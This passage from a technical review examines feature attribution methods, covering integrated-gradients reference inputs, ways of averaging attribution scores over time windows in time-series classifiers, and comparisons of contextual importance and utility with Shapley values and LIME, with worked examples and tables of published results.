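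The middle of the range is also not the decision threshold. The boy's fare has a negative influence at $r=0.5$, but his chance of survival stays above 0.5 across the fare's whole interval, so no fare would have changed the predicted class. Choosing $r$ separately for each feature so that its reference output equals the threshold $T$ does not solve this problem. The formula then gives $(f(x)-T)/(\text{MAX}-\text{MIN})$ for every feature, so the influences are all identical and cannot show which feature matters. If the threshold lies outside a feature's interval, as it does for the fare, the required $r$ also falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Contextual influence can show whether a value is good or bad for its feature, but a reference input like that of Izzo and colleagues is better for users who need scores relative to a threshold.

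With many classes, an output of 0.5 is far from undecided. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the undecided output of a classifier with $C$ classes as $1/C$ for each class, which is 0.25 for the four mental states in the body-sensor study and 0.001 for a thousand kinds of object. The paper also allows a different reference, a tie between two chosen classes, which is suited to explaining why the model scored one above the other.

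Tan searches for an input that makes the class probabilities as equal as possible and uses it as the reference for every prediction of the model. In small synthetic problems with known answers, IG came closest to the correct scores with references of this kind. Tan then tested networks that read handwritten digits. Zero was nearly neutral for some of these networks but not for two of them, and for those two the best-performing references were also away from zero. The digits have no known correct scores, so Tan judged each reference by its agreement with a vote among several attribution methods, which is weaker evidence.

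Martino and Tschiatschek instead change each input gradually until its class probabilities approach equality, and add up the gradients along the way. This removes the need to pick a reference input by hand. But each prediction has its own end point, and the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output at the original input and at that end point, where the class probabilities may still be unequal.

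### How much the choice matters in image models

Recent measurements show that plain IG is very sensitive to the reference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a measure that is higher when adding the top-scoring pixels quickly restores the prediction and removing them quickly destroys it.

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
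|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG's result nearly doubles when the reference is a blurred copy of the image instead of a black image. Guided IG, a variant with a different path, does much better than IG with the black reference but slightly worse with the blurred one. Spectral IG, the method the paper proposes, varies least with the choice of reference.

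Such tests also depend on a reference value, because they must replace each removed pixel with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a linear model that IG is among the best methods in a deletion test that replaces pixels with zeros, whereas the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test uses uniform noise. A method may therefore do well because it suits the replacement values the test uses.

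Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They tested twelve references on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101, using ERIG, their own variant of IG. The references included black, white and other single colours, random noise, and blurred and scrambled versions of the image. One of their measures is the overlap between the high-scoring pixels and the object, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

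| Reference | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| White | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Average colour | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Scrambled windows | 0.027 | 0.137 |

Single-colour references gave nearly the same overlap as black on both models. The effect of other references depended on the model. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but barely changed it on ResNet101, where uniform noise gave the best overlap. Using a random single colour for each image made the scores on ResNet101 about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the input, but had no such effect on EVA-02. Myana and colleagues conclude that a reference's family does not predict its effect on a given model.

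The reassuring result for single colours may not carry over to plain IG. ERIG divides each change in the output among the pixels according to their squared gradients, without the factor $x_i - x_i'$. A black pixel can therefore get a high score against a black reference, which is impossible in IG. Squaring the gradients also removes information about whether each pixel raises or lowers the output, so we can learn little from these figures about how often a new reference would turn a feature's score from positive to negative.

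## What averaging over time windows keeps and loses

A classifier of sensor recordings or hospital charts receives several signals over a stretch of time, so an attribution method returns a score for each signal at each time step. Three seconds of data from eight body sensors, at ten readings per second, produce 240 scores. To make the scores easier to read, people reduce them to one per signal or per window of time. They can average the readings before the classifier receives them, average the scores afterwards, or replace all the readings in a window at once and record the single change in the output.

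These operations can give very different results. For example, an alarm might output 1 if any of six readings is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary readings are 0 and spikes are 1. The score is the drop in the alarm's output when we replace the readings with zeros.

| Operation | One spike | Two spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the six readings, then compute the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Compute a score for each reading, then average | 0.17 | 0 |
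| Replace all six readings at once | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the readings reduces one spike to 0.17 and two spikes to 0.33, so the alarm does not go off and every score is 0. Those scores are correct for the averaged readings, but they do not explain why the alarm went off on the original ones.

Averaging the scores works for one spike, although the average understates the importance of a reading that set off the alarm alone. With two spikes, removing either one leaves the other to set off the alarm, so both score 0, like the two inputs of the OR function at $(1,1)$. Shapley values would give each spike 0.5, for an average of 0.17. Replacing the whole window gives a score of 1 in both cases but does not show where in the window the spikes were.

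### Signed mean, absolute mean and maximum

Averaging scores also requires deciding how to treat their signs. Suppose one signal has the scores +0.6, +0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0 at six time steps. The last column shows what happens if the window includes six more steps with a score of 0.

| Summary | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute mean | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Largest absolute score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
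| Positive and negative parts, averaged separately | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

The signed mean measures the signal's net influence, and here the positive and negative scores cancel. The absolute mean shows that the signal was active, but it halves when the window doubles because the extra steps score zero. The maximum stays the same in the longer window, but it would also be the same if only one step had scored 0.6.

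For a complete method such as integrated gradients (IG), the scores of all signals at all $T$ steps add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. The signals' signed means therefore add up to $(f(x)-f(x'))/T$, and multiplying this sum by $T$ recovers the full change in the output. The absolute mean and the maximum do not preserve this relationship.

They also respond differently to noise. If a signal's scores are pure noise around 0, the signed mean approaches 0 as the window grows, while the absolute mean settles at a positive value. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that value is about 0.4, the same as in the six-step example. The maximum tends to rise with window length, because an extreme score is more likely to occur over more steps.

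Keeping two averages avoids much of this loss. Adding the positive and negative parts in the table gives the signed mean, and adding their sizes gives the absolute mean. *TimeSliver* (2026) describes a time-series classifier with built-in explanations that computes separate positive and negative scores for each time segment. Displaying both would show that the signal pushed the output in both directions, but not in which order.

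### The same range with a different meaning

Averaging contextual importance (CI) scores over a time window keeps the result between 0 and 1, but the average may no longer measure what the separate scores measured. If one signal has a CI of 0.5 at each of four steps and another has CIs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, both average 0.5, but only in the second can a single reading move the output across its whole range. The average can equal or understate the joint CI of the window but cannot exceed it, because the joint CI is never smaller than the largest single CI.

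Some programs save time by computing one Shapley value for a window of readings and assigning it to every reading in the window. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) points out that the scores then add up to too much. If a window of ten readings has a Shapley value of 0.3, the ten copies add up to 3. The paper instead divides the value equally, so each reading gets 0.03 and the total stays 0.3.

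Dividing a segment's Shapley value equally among its readings can rank the readings differently than copying the full value to each one. If a second segment has two readings and a Shapley value of 0.1, equal division gives each of them 0.05, which is more than each reading in the first segment gets. Copying ranks the first segment's readings higher, because each gets 0.3 and each reading in the second segment gets 0.1. Neither ranking is evidence about single readings, because the method only changed whole segments.

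Averages of shares need particular care. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, train models to respect a ranking of features that an expert or a larger model supplies. For this they need one number per signal, which they call the Relative Importance Score. Their models produce an output at every time step $t$. They first add up the IG scores of signal $k$ for that output, over all readings up to $t$, and call the total $h_{t,k}$. They then turn the totals into signed shares and average the shares over time:

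$$H_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{h_{t,k}}{\varepsilon+\sum_j |h_{t,j}|}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each share lies between −1 and 1, so $H_k$ does too. Values with opposite signs can cancel twice, once within $h_{t,k}$ and again in the average over $t$.

Here is an invented case with two signals and three outputs.

| Signal | Total at $t=1$ | Total at $t=2$ | Total at $t=3$ | Average of the shares | Share of the summed totals |
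|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.75 | +0.28 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −0.72 |

Signal A scores three times as high as B in the fifth column, although B had by far the largest influence on any output. A was the only active signal at the first two steps, when the outputs hardly moved. Averaging the shares, as in Katakam's global rankings, gives each of those steps as much weight as the third. The average of the shares is a defensible measure of which signal usually dominates, but only the share of the summed totals makes sense as a measure of total influence.

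Fouladi and Rahmani interpret a positive score as a contribution in the direction of the output's change. This is true only when the output is above its value at the reference. If the output has fallen below that value, the signals that lowered it have negative scores, and a signal with a positive score raised the output, opposite to the overall change.

Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment cannot show whether averaging over time is useful, because it used a single time step. They trained a linear model with ten features to imitate a small neural network's ranking of those features. The model's validation error was 292 with the ranking constraints and 1,004 without them, though both versions followed the ranking almost equally well. The unconstrained model had probably not finished training. They suggest that it had settled in a poor minimum, but a linear model's squared error has no poor local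 minima.

### Changing a whole window at once

Neighbouring readings in a time series are often nearly identical, which makes scores for single readings unreliable even when none of them is 0. In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) argue that shuffling one time step at a time ignores the correlations within a series, so their method, TIME, applies permutation importance to windows. It replaces a window of one signal with the same window from another case and records how much the model's loss rises.

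Their formula for additive models shows how far the average score of single readings can fall below the score of the whole window. Suppose a model adds up 30 identical readings, each with variance $v$, and predicts the target perfectly. With squared error, shuffling one reading raises the loss by $2v$, and shuffling all 30 together raises it by $2\times 30^2\,v = 1{,}800v$. The average single-reading score is therefore 1/900 of the window's score, and the sum of all 30 single-reading scores is 1/30 of it.

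TIME also searches for the window of the signal that the model relies on. It cuts as many steps as possible from the beginning and end of the series, as long as the importance of each cut part, measured by shuffling that part alone, stays below a small share of the signal's total importance. It then shuffles the order of the readings inside the remaining window. If the loss rises, the model uses their order, which an average of step scores cannot show.

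Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 synthetic datasets, each with ten signals of 20 steps. The models relied mainly on five of the signals.

| Method | Relevant signals found | Irrelevant signals among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93.0% | 3.7% |
| Shuffling single steps | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| SAGE, a global version of SHAP | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| LIME | 71.0% | 29.0% |

Part of the gap may come from how they summarised the other methods. For each signal, they averaged only the non-zero step scores. A signal with one accidental score of 0.3 and 19 zeros therefore ranks above one with ten genuine scores of 0.2. The data also suited TIME, which assumes that each signal has one unbroken important window, because the models had been built with such windows.

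Sood and Craven analysed a network that predicted patient deaths from real hospital data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. TIME kept 31 of 76 features and mostly selected windows late in that period. A network retrained on only those features and windows did almost as well as the original, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.838. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Networks trained on randomly chosen features and windows had an average AUC of 0.801.

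*SSET* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2024) applies the same idea to single predictions about people's mental states. Its rationale is that bodily responses unfold over many readings, so changing one reading may not affect the predicted state. The method first finds the signals that matter by replacing whole signals with those of training cases from other classes. It then slides a window along each of these signals and replaces only the readings inside the window. If no window lowers the predicted probability enough, the method widens the window and tries again.

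The score of the window's central step is the drop in probability plus a bonus for short windows, capped at 1. Neighbouring steps get a fixed fraction of that score, and where windows overlap, each step keeps its highest score. The cap keeps scores within the usual range, but because of the bonus, a score of 0.8 no longer means the probability fell by 80 percentage points. The fixed fraction is an assumption, since the method never measured the neighbours' separate effects.

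### WinIT and delayed effects

Some models issue a new prediction at every time step, and a reading may affect a prediction only after a delay. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT for this case. To measure how much a signal's reading at time $a$ mattered to the prediction at time $b$, WinIT compares two removals. The first removes the signal from $a$ to $b$, and the second removes it from $a+1$ to $b$. The score is the difference between their effects:

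$$I(a,b)=i_a^b-i_{a+1}^b \quad (a<b), \qquad I(b,b)=i_b^b.$$

Here $i_a^b$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities when the signal is missing from $a$ to $b$. A second network fills the gap with plausible values based on earlier readings.

Suppose a spike at step 5 changes the prediction from step 7 onwards, and removing the spike changes the two class probabilities by 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. For the prediction at step 7, removing steps 5 to 7 has an effect of 0.8 and removing steps 6 to 7 has none, so the spike scores the difference, 0.8. Step 4 scores 0 because removing steps 4 to 7 has the same effect as removing steps 5 to 7, since both remove the spike. Step 6 also scores 0, because the spike remains whether steps 6 and 7 are removed or only step 7.

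For a fixed prediction, the intermediate terms cancel when the differences are summed, so the scores of the last $N$ readings add up to the effect of removing all of them together. WinIT therefore does not overlook redundant readings. If spikes at steps 3 and 5 can each trigger the prediction alone, the effect appears only when the removal reaches back to step 3, so the earlier spike gets the whole score and the later one gets 0.

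WinIT gives each reading one score by averaging $I(a,b)$ over the next $N$ predictions, including the one at time $a$. It averages over the predictions that the reading may affect, not over the signal's readings. In the spike example, the score changes with the window length $N$. It is 0 for $N=2$, because the effect has not begun, 0.27 for $N=3$, and 0.64 for $N=10$.

Leung and colleagues found the matching pattern in synthetic data with a two-step delay. WinIT's accuracy in locating the decisive spike rose sharply until $N=3$ and then levelled off. FIT, an older method that measures an observation's effect only on the prediction at the same time step, scored 0.80 out of 1 without the delay but 0.002 with it, while WinIT's score fell only from 1.0 to 0.996.

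They also compared the mean with the maximum over the prediction window. The test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and a network that predicted death from 28 hourly measurements. They masked the highest-scoring readings and measured how far the network's AUC fell from its original 0.81. A larger fall suggests that the network needed the masked readings.

| Summary over predictions | AUC drop, top 5% of all readings | AUC drop, top 50 readings per patient |
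|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| Maximum | 0.066 | 0.063 |

Leung and colleagues say the mean does better because it favours readings that matter to several predictions over readings that matter to one. The gap in the first column is not large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.008 for both summaries. The result also concerns averaging over predictions, so it does not show that a mean is the better way to combine a signal's readings.

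### Opposite signs in removal tests

The cancellation in signed means can also affect tests that compare attribution methods. A common test removes the highest-scoring readings all at once and measures the change in the prediction. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, show that this test favours methods whose chosen readings all push the prediction in the same direction.

Suppose the six scores from the first example are the readings' exact contributions to a logit. A perfect method ranks the four non-zero readings first, but removing them together leaves the logit unchanged because their contributions cancel. If a poor method picks four readings that contribute only +0.1 each, removing them changes the logit by 0.4, so the poor method scores higher on a removal test.

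Jang and colleagues remove the readings one at a time instead and add up the sizes of the successive changes. In the example, the perfect method now gets 2.4 and the poor one still gets 0.4. Their measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), applies this to the class probabilities:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\rVert_1,$$

where $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input without the $k$ readings that have the largest absolute scores. A higher CPD is better. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts with the smallest absolute scores, so a lower value is better.

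Jang and colleagues acknowledge that removing positive and negative readings alternately can inflate CPD. Suppose four readings contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to a logit of 0. Removing both positive readings first pushes the probability close to 0, where further changes are small, and the changes in probability total about 1.0. Alternating between positive and negative readings keeps returning the probability to 0.5, and the total rises to 1.8. The four readings have equal absolute scores, so the difference comes only from how the test breaks the tie. Jang and colleagues ask users not to exploit the signs when ordering the readings.

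The TIMING paper's own method, also called TIMING, changes how IG handles time. With a reference of zeros, ordinary IG scales up the whole recording together, so the proportions between readings never change. TIMING leaves randomly chosen segments at their real values while it scales the others, and averages over many such choices. The gradients then also reflect what happens when part of a temporal pattern is missing. However, TIMING does not guarantee completeness, meaning that the scores may not add up to the change in the output.

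On MIMIC-III, with zeros in place of the 50 removed readings, TIMING reached a CPD of 0.366 and plain IG 0.342. Keeping single random readings instead of segments gave a CPD of up to 0.354. These gaps are similar to or smaller than the standard errors of about 0.02. The advantage was much larger on data from industrial boilers, where TIMING scored 1.578 and IG 0.752. TIMING was less good at finding the readings that determined the label in synthetic data. On one dataset, two mask-based methods did this better, even though TIMING had the highest CPD.

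The strongest result concerns older methods. The next table sets the two hospital tests side by side, each with 50 readings per patient.

| Method | AUC drop, Leung and colleagues | CPD, Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Dynamask, which learns a mask | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| IG | 0.020 | 0.342 |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. In the first, Leung and colleagues masked each chosen reading together with all later readings of that signal, and measured accuracy against the patients' real outcomes. Jang and colleagues removed one reading at a time and measured how much the prediction changed, whether or not it became less accurate. WinIT scores a reading by the extra effect of removing it when the later readings are also missing, so the first kind of removal probably suits it better. Cancelling signs are therefore only one possible reason for IG's poor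 results in older tests. The first column is more relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails for the rest of the day.

### Signed and absolute averages in channel selection

Engineers also average scores to decide which sensors to keep. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) average attribution scores rather than learned sensor weights like those in *CAFO*. They compute these scores for a fast classifier, choose the most important channels (signals), and train slower classifiers on those channels alone.

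Their procedure averages twice. For each recording, it takes the signed mean of a channel's scores over time. It then combines the recordings in two ways:

$$\text{signed: }\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\right|, \qquad \text{absolute: }\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i|,$$

where $A_i$ is the channel's mean score in recording $i$. A channel with means of +0.2 and −0.2 in two recordings gets 0 from the first formula and 0.2 from the second. The first thus favours channels that push in a consistent direction, and the second favours active channels. For each ranking, the procedure keeps the channels above the point where the scores level off, and the final selection contains only the channels on both lists.

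The absolute formula takes absolute values only after the scores have been averaged over time, so it misses a channel whose scores cancel within each recording. The signal with scores of +0.6, +0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0 before either formula applies, so both rank it last. The same could happen to a channel that carries a wave, if the peaks raise the output and the troughs lower it. Taking absolute values before averaging over time would prevent this cancellation.

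In a synthetic test with 20 useful and 20 useless channels, no version of the procedure selected a useless one. The number of useful channels it found depended heavily on the reference value. With the simpler of two attribution methods, it found 19 when the reference was an average of typical recordings from each class, and four when the reference was all zeros. On four real datasets, the most accurate version discarded 82 percent of the channels on average, while mean accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.692. Accuracy still fell in some cases, such as from 0.677 to 0.598 for one classifier on brain recordings of people looking at faces.

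Serramazza and colleagues call the two formulas complementary, but they report results only for the channels on both lists. Their experiments therefore show that the combination can work, but not whether the signed or the absolute average would do as well alone.

### Window length, overlap and stability

The length of the classifier's input windows and the overlap between them affect the scores even before averaging. If each 30-step window shares 10 steps with the next, some readings fall into one window and others into two. With an overlap of 20 steps, most readings fall into three. The classifier makes a separate prediction for each window, so a reading may score +0.3 in one and −0.1 in the next, and the average of +0.1 doesn't match its score for either prediction.

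In *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2022), the group that developed SSET studied how stable such scores are. They applied LIME, IG and SmoothGrad to a network that recognises mental states from WESAD and MAHNOB-HCI, the body-sensor recordings used in their 2020 study. The standard windows had 30 steps and overlapped by 10. For each window, they collected similar windows from the training data and made altered copies by adding noise to one half of the window. Of these, they kept only those with the same predicted class as the original, and measured the Euclidean distance between their scores and the original's.

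| Measure | Half of the window with noise | Summary of the distances |
|---|---|---|
| Max short-term sensitivity | Later half | The largest distance among the copies and training windows |
| Max long-term sensitivity | Earlier half | The same |
| Average short-term sensitivity | Later half | The mean distance of the copies and that of the training windows, averaged |
| Average long-term sensitivity | Earlier half | The same |

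The short-term and long-term measures mostly gave similar results. Sensitivity was higher for smaller windows, but the overlap also differed: the 30-step windows had an overlap of 10, and the 60-step windows had an overlap of 20. A third setting, with 30 steps and an overlap of 20, helps separate the effects of window size and overlap. The table gives the approximate fall in max short-term sensitivity on WESAD, compared with the standard windows.

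| Method | 30 steps, overlap 20 | 60 steps, overlap 20 |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.1 |

For IG and SmoothGrad, about half of the fall appears when only the overlap changes. Dilution may explain some of the rest. If the same total IG score spreads evenly over twice as many steps, each score halves, and so does each difference between two sets of scores. There are twice as many differences, so the Euclidean distance falls to $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71, of its original value. Longer windows would then look 29 percent less sensitive even if the pattern of scores were no more stable.

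Differences in scale also make the methods harder to compare. SmoothGrad's average max short-term sensitivity was about 12.5 on WESAD and 3.0 on MAHNOB-HCI, while IG and LIME stayed below 1 on both. Fouladgar and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothGrad's larger scores may be the cause. SmoothGrad's scores are slopes and IG's are changes in the output, so they have different units. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten makes it ten times as "sensitive" by these measures. Dividing each distance by the size of the original window's scores would remove that effect.

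To save time, the study also gave LIME only 50 altered copies of each window, from which it had to estimate weights for 240 readings on WESAD. Fifty copies cannot determine 240 weights without extra constraints, and a different random sample could change the scores for the same window.

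## Comparisons with Shapley values, LIME and other methods

The most detailed comparisons of contextual importance and utility (CIU) with Shapley values and LIME come from Främling, who developed CIU. In a 2023 paper, Främling applied the methods to two functions with known answers and two public datasets, and repeated each calculation 50 times to see how much the scores varied. For global scores, Främling averaged contextual importance (CI) and absolute Shapley values over 500 or 1,000 random cases and compared the results with permutation importance.

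### Two known functions

The linear function was the one from the first section, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the features $x_1$ to $x_4$. These are the average scores at the midpoint, where every feature equals 0.5.

| Feature | CI | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| $x_3$ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
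| $x_4$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

CI returns the weights, while the influences are all close to 0. Främling picked average cases to make this contrast as clear as possible. At $(1,1,1,1)$ the exact Shapley values would be 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, in the same proportions as the weights.

The absolute Shapley values, averaged over 1,000 random cases, also gave shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, though single runs differed by up to about 0.05. The shares match the weights because all four features have the same spread. If $x_1$ stayed close to 0.5 in nearly every case, its Shapley share would shrink towards 0, but its CI over the full range would still be 0.4.

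The non-linear function was

$$f(x) = 0.7\,g(x_1) + 0.3\,g(x_2) + x_3^2 + 2x_4^4 - 1.5x_4^2, \qquad g(t) = t\sin(10t).$$

Främling trained a boosted-tree model to imitate a function that is the sum of four separate terms, one for each feature. The correct contextual importance (CI) of each feature is therefore the range of its term divided by the sum of the four ranges, which is easy to calculate by hand.

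| Feature | Correct CI | CI, 2023 paper | Shapley share | Permutation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| $x_2$ | 12.9% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| $x_3$ | 32.1% | 33.3% | 39.5% | 36.4% |
| $x_4$ | 25.1% | 25.2% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

All three methods rank the features in the same order, but CI gives $x_4$ about five percentage points more than the others. The term for $x_4$ stays between −0.28 and 0 until $x_4$ reaches 0.87, then climbs to 0.5 over the last 13 percent of the range. CI counts that climb in full for every case, while Shapley values and permutation importance give it less weight because few cases fall in that range.

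The local scores at one near-average case, $(0.63, 0.63, 0.59, 0.81)$, are harder to reconcile. For $x_4$, the average Shapley value was −0.040 and the average LIME score was +0.216. Both are right, but they make different comparisons. The Shapley value is negative because the $x_4$ term equals −0.12 at 0.81, slightly below its average of −0.08 in the training data. The R version of LIME sorts each numerical feature into four bins by default and scores the bin instead of the exact value. The $x_4$ term averages +0.06 in the top quarter of the range and −0.15 in the rest, a difference of almost 0.22. LIME's score correctly indicates that a value in the top quarter usually raises the output, although 0.81 does not.

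### Titanic and Adult

The Titanic data cover 2,179 people, and a random forest predicted who survived. The next table shows each feature's share of global importance.

| Feature | Permutation | CI | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Class | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| Age | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| Fare | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
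| Siblings or spouse aboard | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

CI ranks class first and the other two methods rank sex first, although Främling writes that all the methods agree on the order. The gap between class and sex under CI is 0.018, and each figure varied by only about 0.005 between runs, so the CI ordering is unlikely to be due to chance.

The CI column adds up to 1, as it does for the Adult data below. The CI values of interacting features need not add up to 1, and for the eight-year-old boy discussed earlier they add up to almost 2. Främling mentions normalising only the Shapley values and permutation scores, but the CI averages are evidently shares of a total too. A figure of 0.254 therefore does not mean that changing class moves the survival probability by 25 percentage points on average.

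A boosted-tree model predicted whether each of the 30,162 people in the Adult data earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The table lists eight of the twelve features, with the published permutation shares in the third column and a correction to them in the last.

| Feature | CI | Permutation, as published | Shapley | Permutation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 29.9% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 27% |
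| Capital loss | 17.2% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7% |
| Education | 12.0% | 8.9% | 17.8% | 15% |
| Marital status | 10.4% | 10.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Age | 7.8% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 10% |
| Occupation | 7.3% | 8.3% | 12.8% | 8% |
| Hours per week | 5.8% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 2% |
| Race | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0% |

The published permutation share for race, 7.6 percent, shows a problem with all the shares. Race has a CI and a Shapley value of 0, so the model apparently ignores it, and shuffling it cannot increase the error. The published shares make sense if the software divided the error after shuffling by the original error, because an unused feature then scores 1 instead of 0. Normalising twelve scores slightly above 1 gives twelve shares of around 8 percent. The last column shows the shares after subtracting race's share from each one and normalising again. These values are approximate because the published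 figures are rounded.

Before the correction, capital gain appeared three times as important under CI as under permutation importance, but after it the two measures nearly agree. Främling finds the high Shapley share of marital status difficult to explain, but marital status also has the largest corrected permutation share.

CI still differs from the other methods on capital loss, giving it 17 percent where they give it 5 to 7 percent. Most people in the data have no capital losses, but CI measures how each person's prediction would change at any value up to the largest one. Suppose a rare feature is absent in 99 percent of cases and raises the probability by 0.6 in the rest, while a common one is present in half the cases and raises it by 0.2. Their CIs are 0.6 and 0.2, but their average absolute Shapley values are about 0.012 and 0.1. CI ranks the rare feature first because it could change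 any prediction a great deal, while the Shapley average ranks it last because it seldom does.

Some of the paper's local results also contain errors. The seven Shapley values for the Titanic boy add up to 0.754, but they should add up to his predicted probability, 0.636, minus the average prediction, so their sum cannot exceed 0.636. Främling's conclusion that Shapley values over-emphasise the boy's age is therefore based on figures that cannot all be correct. For the person chosen from the Adult data, Främling describes capital gain as the most important feature, with a value among the best possible. In the table, however, capital gain has a CI of 0.241 and a contextual utility (CU) of only 0.218, and marital status has the highest CI, at 0.520.

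### Variation between runs and running time

Främling found that CIU's scores hardly changed between runs, while Shapley values and LIME scores varied considerably. He calls this variation a challenge for trust in explanations, such as those of credit decisions. The concern is fair for the software tested, but the Shapley values varied because they were estimated by sampling. Four features have only 16 possible subsets, so a program can compute their Shapley values exactly and get the same answer every time if the reference data stay the same. For tree models, TreeSHAP computes the values exactly even with many features. Främling left TreeSHAP out because it works only on trees, although three of the four models in the paper were tree ensembles. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used exact Shapley values for tree models and found LIME less stable in every case.

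Low variation between CIU's runs also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because most runs could miss the same narrow peak in the middle of a feature's range and give the same wrong CI.

The paper reports the following running times in seconds for the global scores.

| Data | Permutation | CI | Shapley | Shapley time divided by CI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 1,460 | 713 | 27,786 | 39 |
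| Non-linear function | 1,861 | 618 | 35,501 | 57 |
| Titanic | 203 | 6,463 | 15,009 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 1,291 | 3,314 | 25,111 | 7.6 |

CI was always faster than sampled Shapley values, but on the real datasets the advantage was much smaller, and permutation importance was faster than both. Främling used the same sample size for all methods and warns that times also depend on the software. The Shapley estimate takes the difference between two model outputs for each sample, so it should need about twice as many outputs as CI, which is close to the ratio of times for Titanic. The ratios of 39 and 57 are probably due more to how the Shapley package handles a training set of 194,481 rows than to the computation Shapley values require.

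### Judging explanations of single cases

The earlier *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* used one case from each of three datasets to check whether the scores were in line with the output and matched the model's observed behaviour. CIU passed both tests in all three cases. LIME failed on an iris flower because it gave petal width a clearly positive score for setosa, a class to which the model gave a probability of 0. It also failed on a Boston house because it ranked bordering the Charles River as the top feature, although this had little effect on the price in the model.

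The case against LIME is reasonable, particularly because the linear model it fitted to the iris classifier explained less than a tenth of the variation in the classifier's outputs. The case against Shapley values is weaker. In the Titanic example, the paper faults them because nearly all the boy's scores were positive although his predicted chance of survival was only 61 percent. But Shapley scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and 61 percent is well above the average, so the boy's total should be positive.

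The test of observed behaviour also favours CIU by construction. The paper checks the scores against plots of the output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. CI and CU are measurements of those same plots, whereas Shapley values also reflect what happens when several features change together, which the plots don't show.

The paper does give a good example of how differences in importance can be lost in a single influence score. For a sombrero-shaped function, one input has a CI of 0.72 and a CU of 0.39, and the other has a CI of 0.18 and a CU of 1. With a neutral reference value of 0.5, their contextual influences are −0.08 and +0.09. The second input's influence is slightly larger in magnitude, although the first input could change the output four times as much.

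### Comparisons by other researchers

Few researchers outside Främling's group have tested CIU, and their results are largely inconclusive. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation* (Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared global rankings from CIU, SHAP and four other tools with the rankings that six human experts expected for a model that predicts homicides. It reports that the tools and the experts agreed about 48 percent of the time. It also describes an earlier comparison, *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (2021), which applied the same six tools to 82 models, built with two algorithms on 41 datasets. That study treats a model as easy to explain when the tools' rankings agree.

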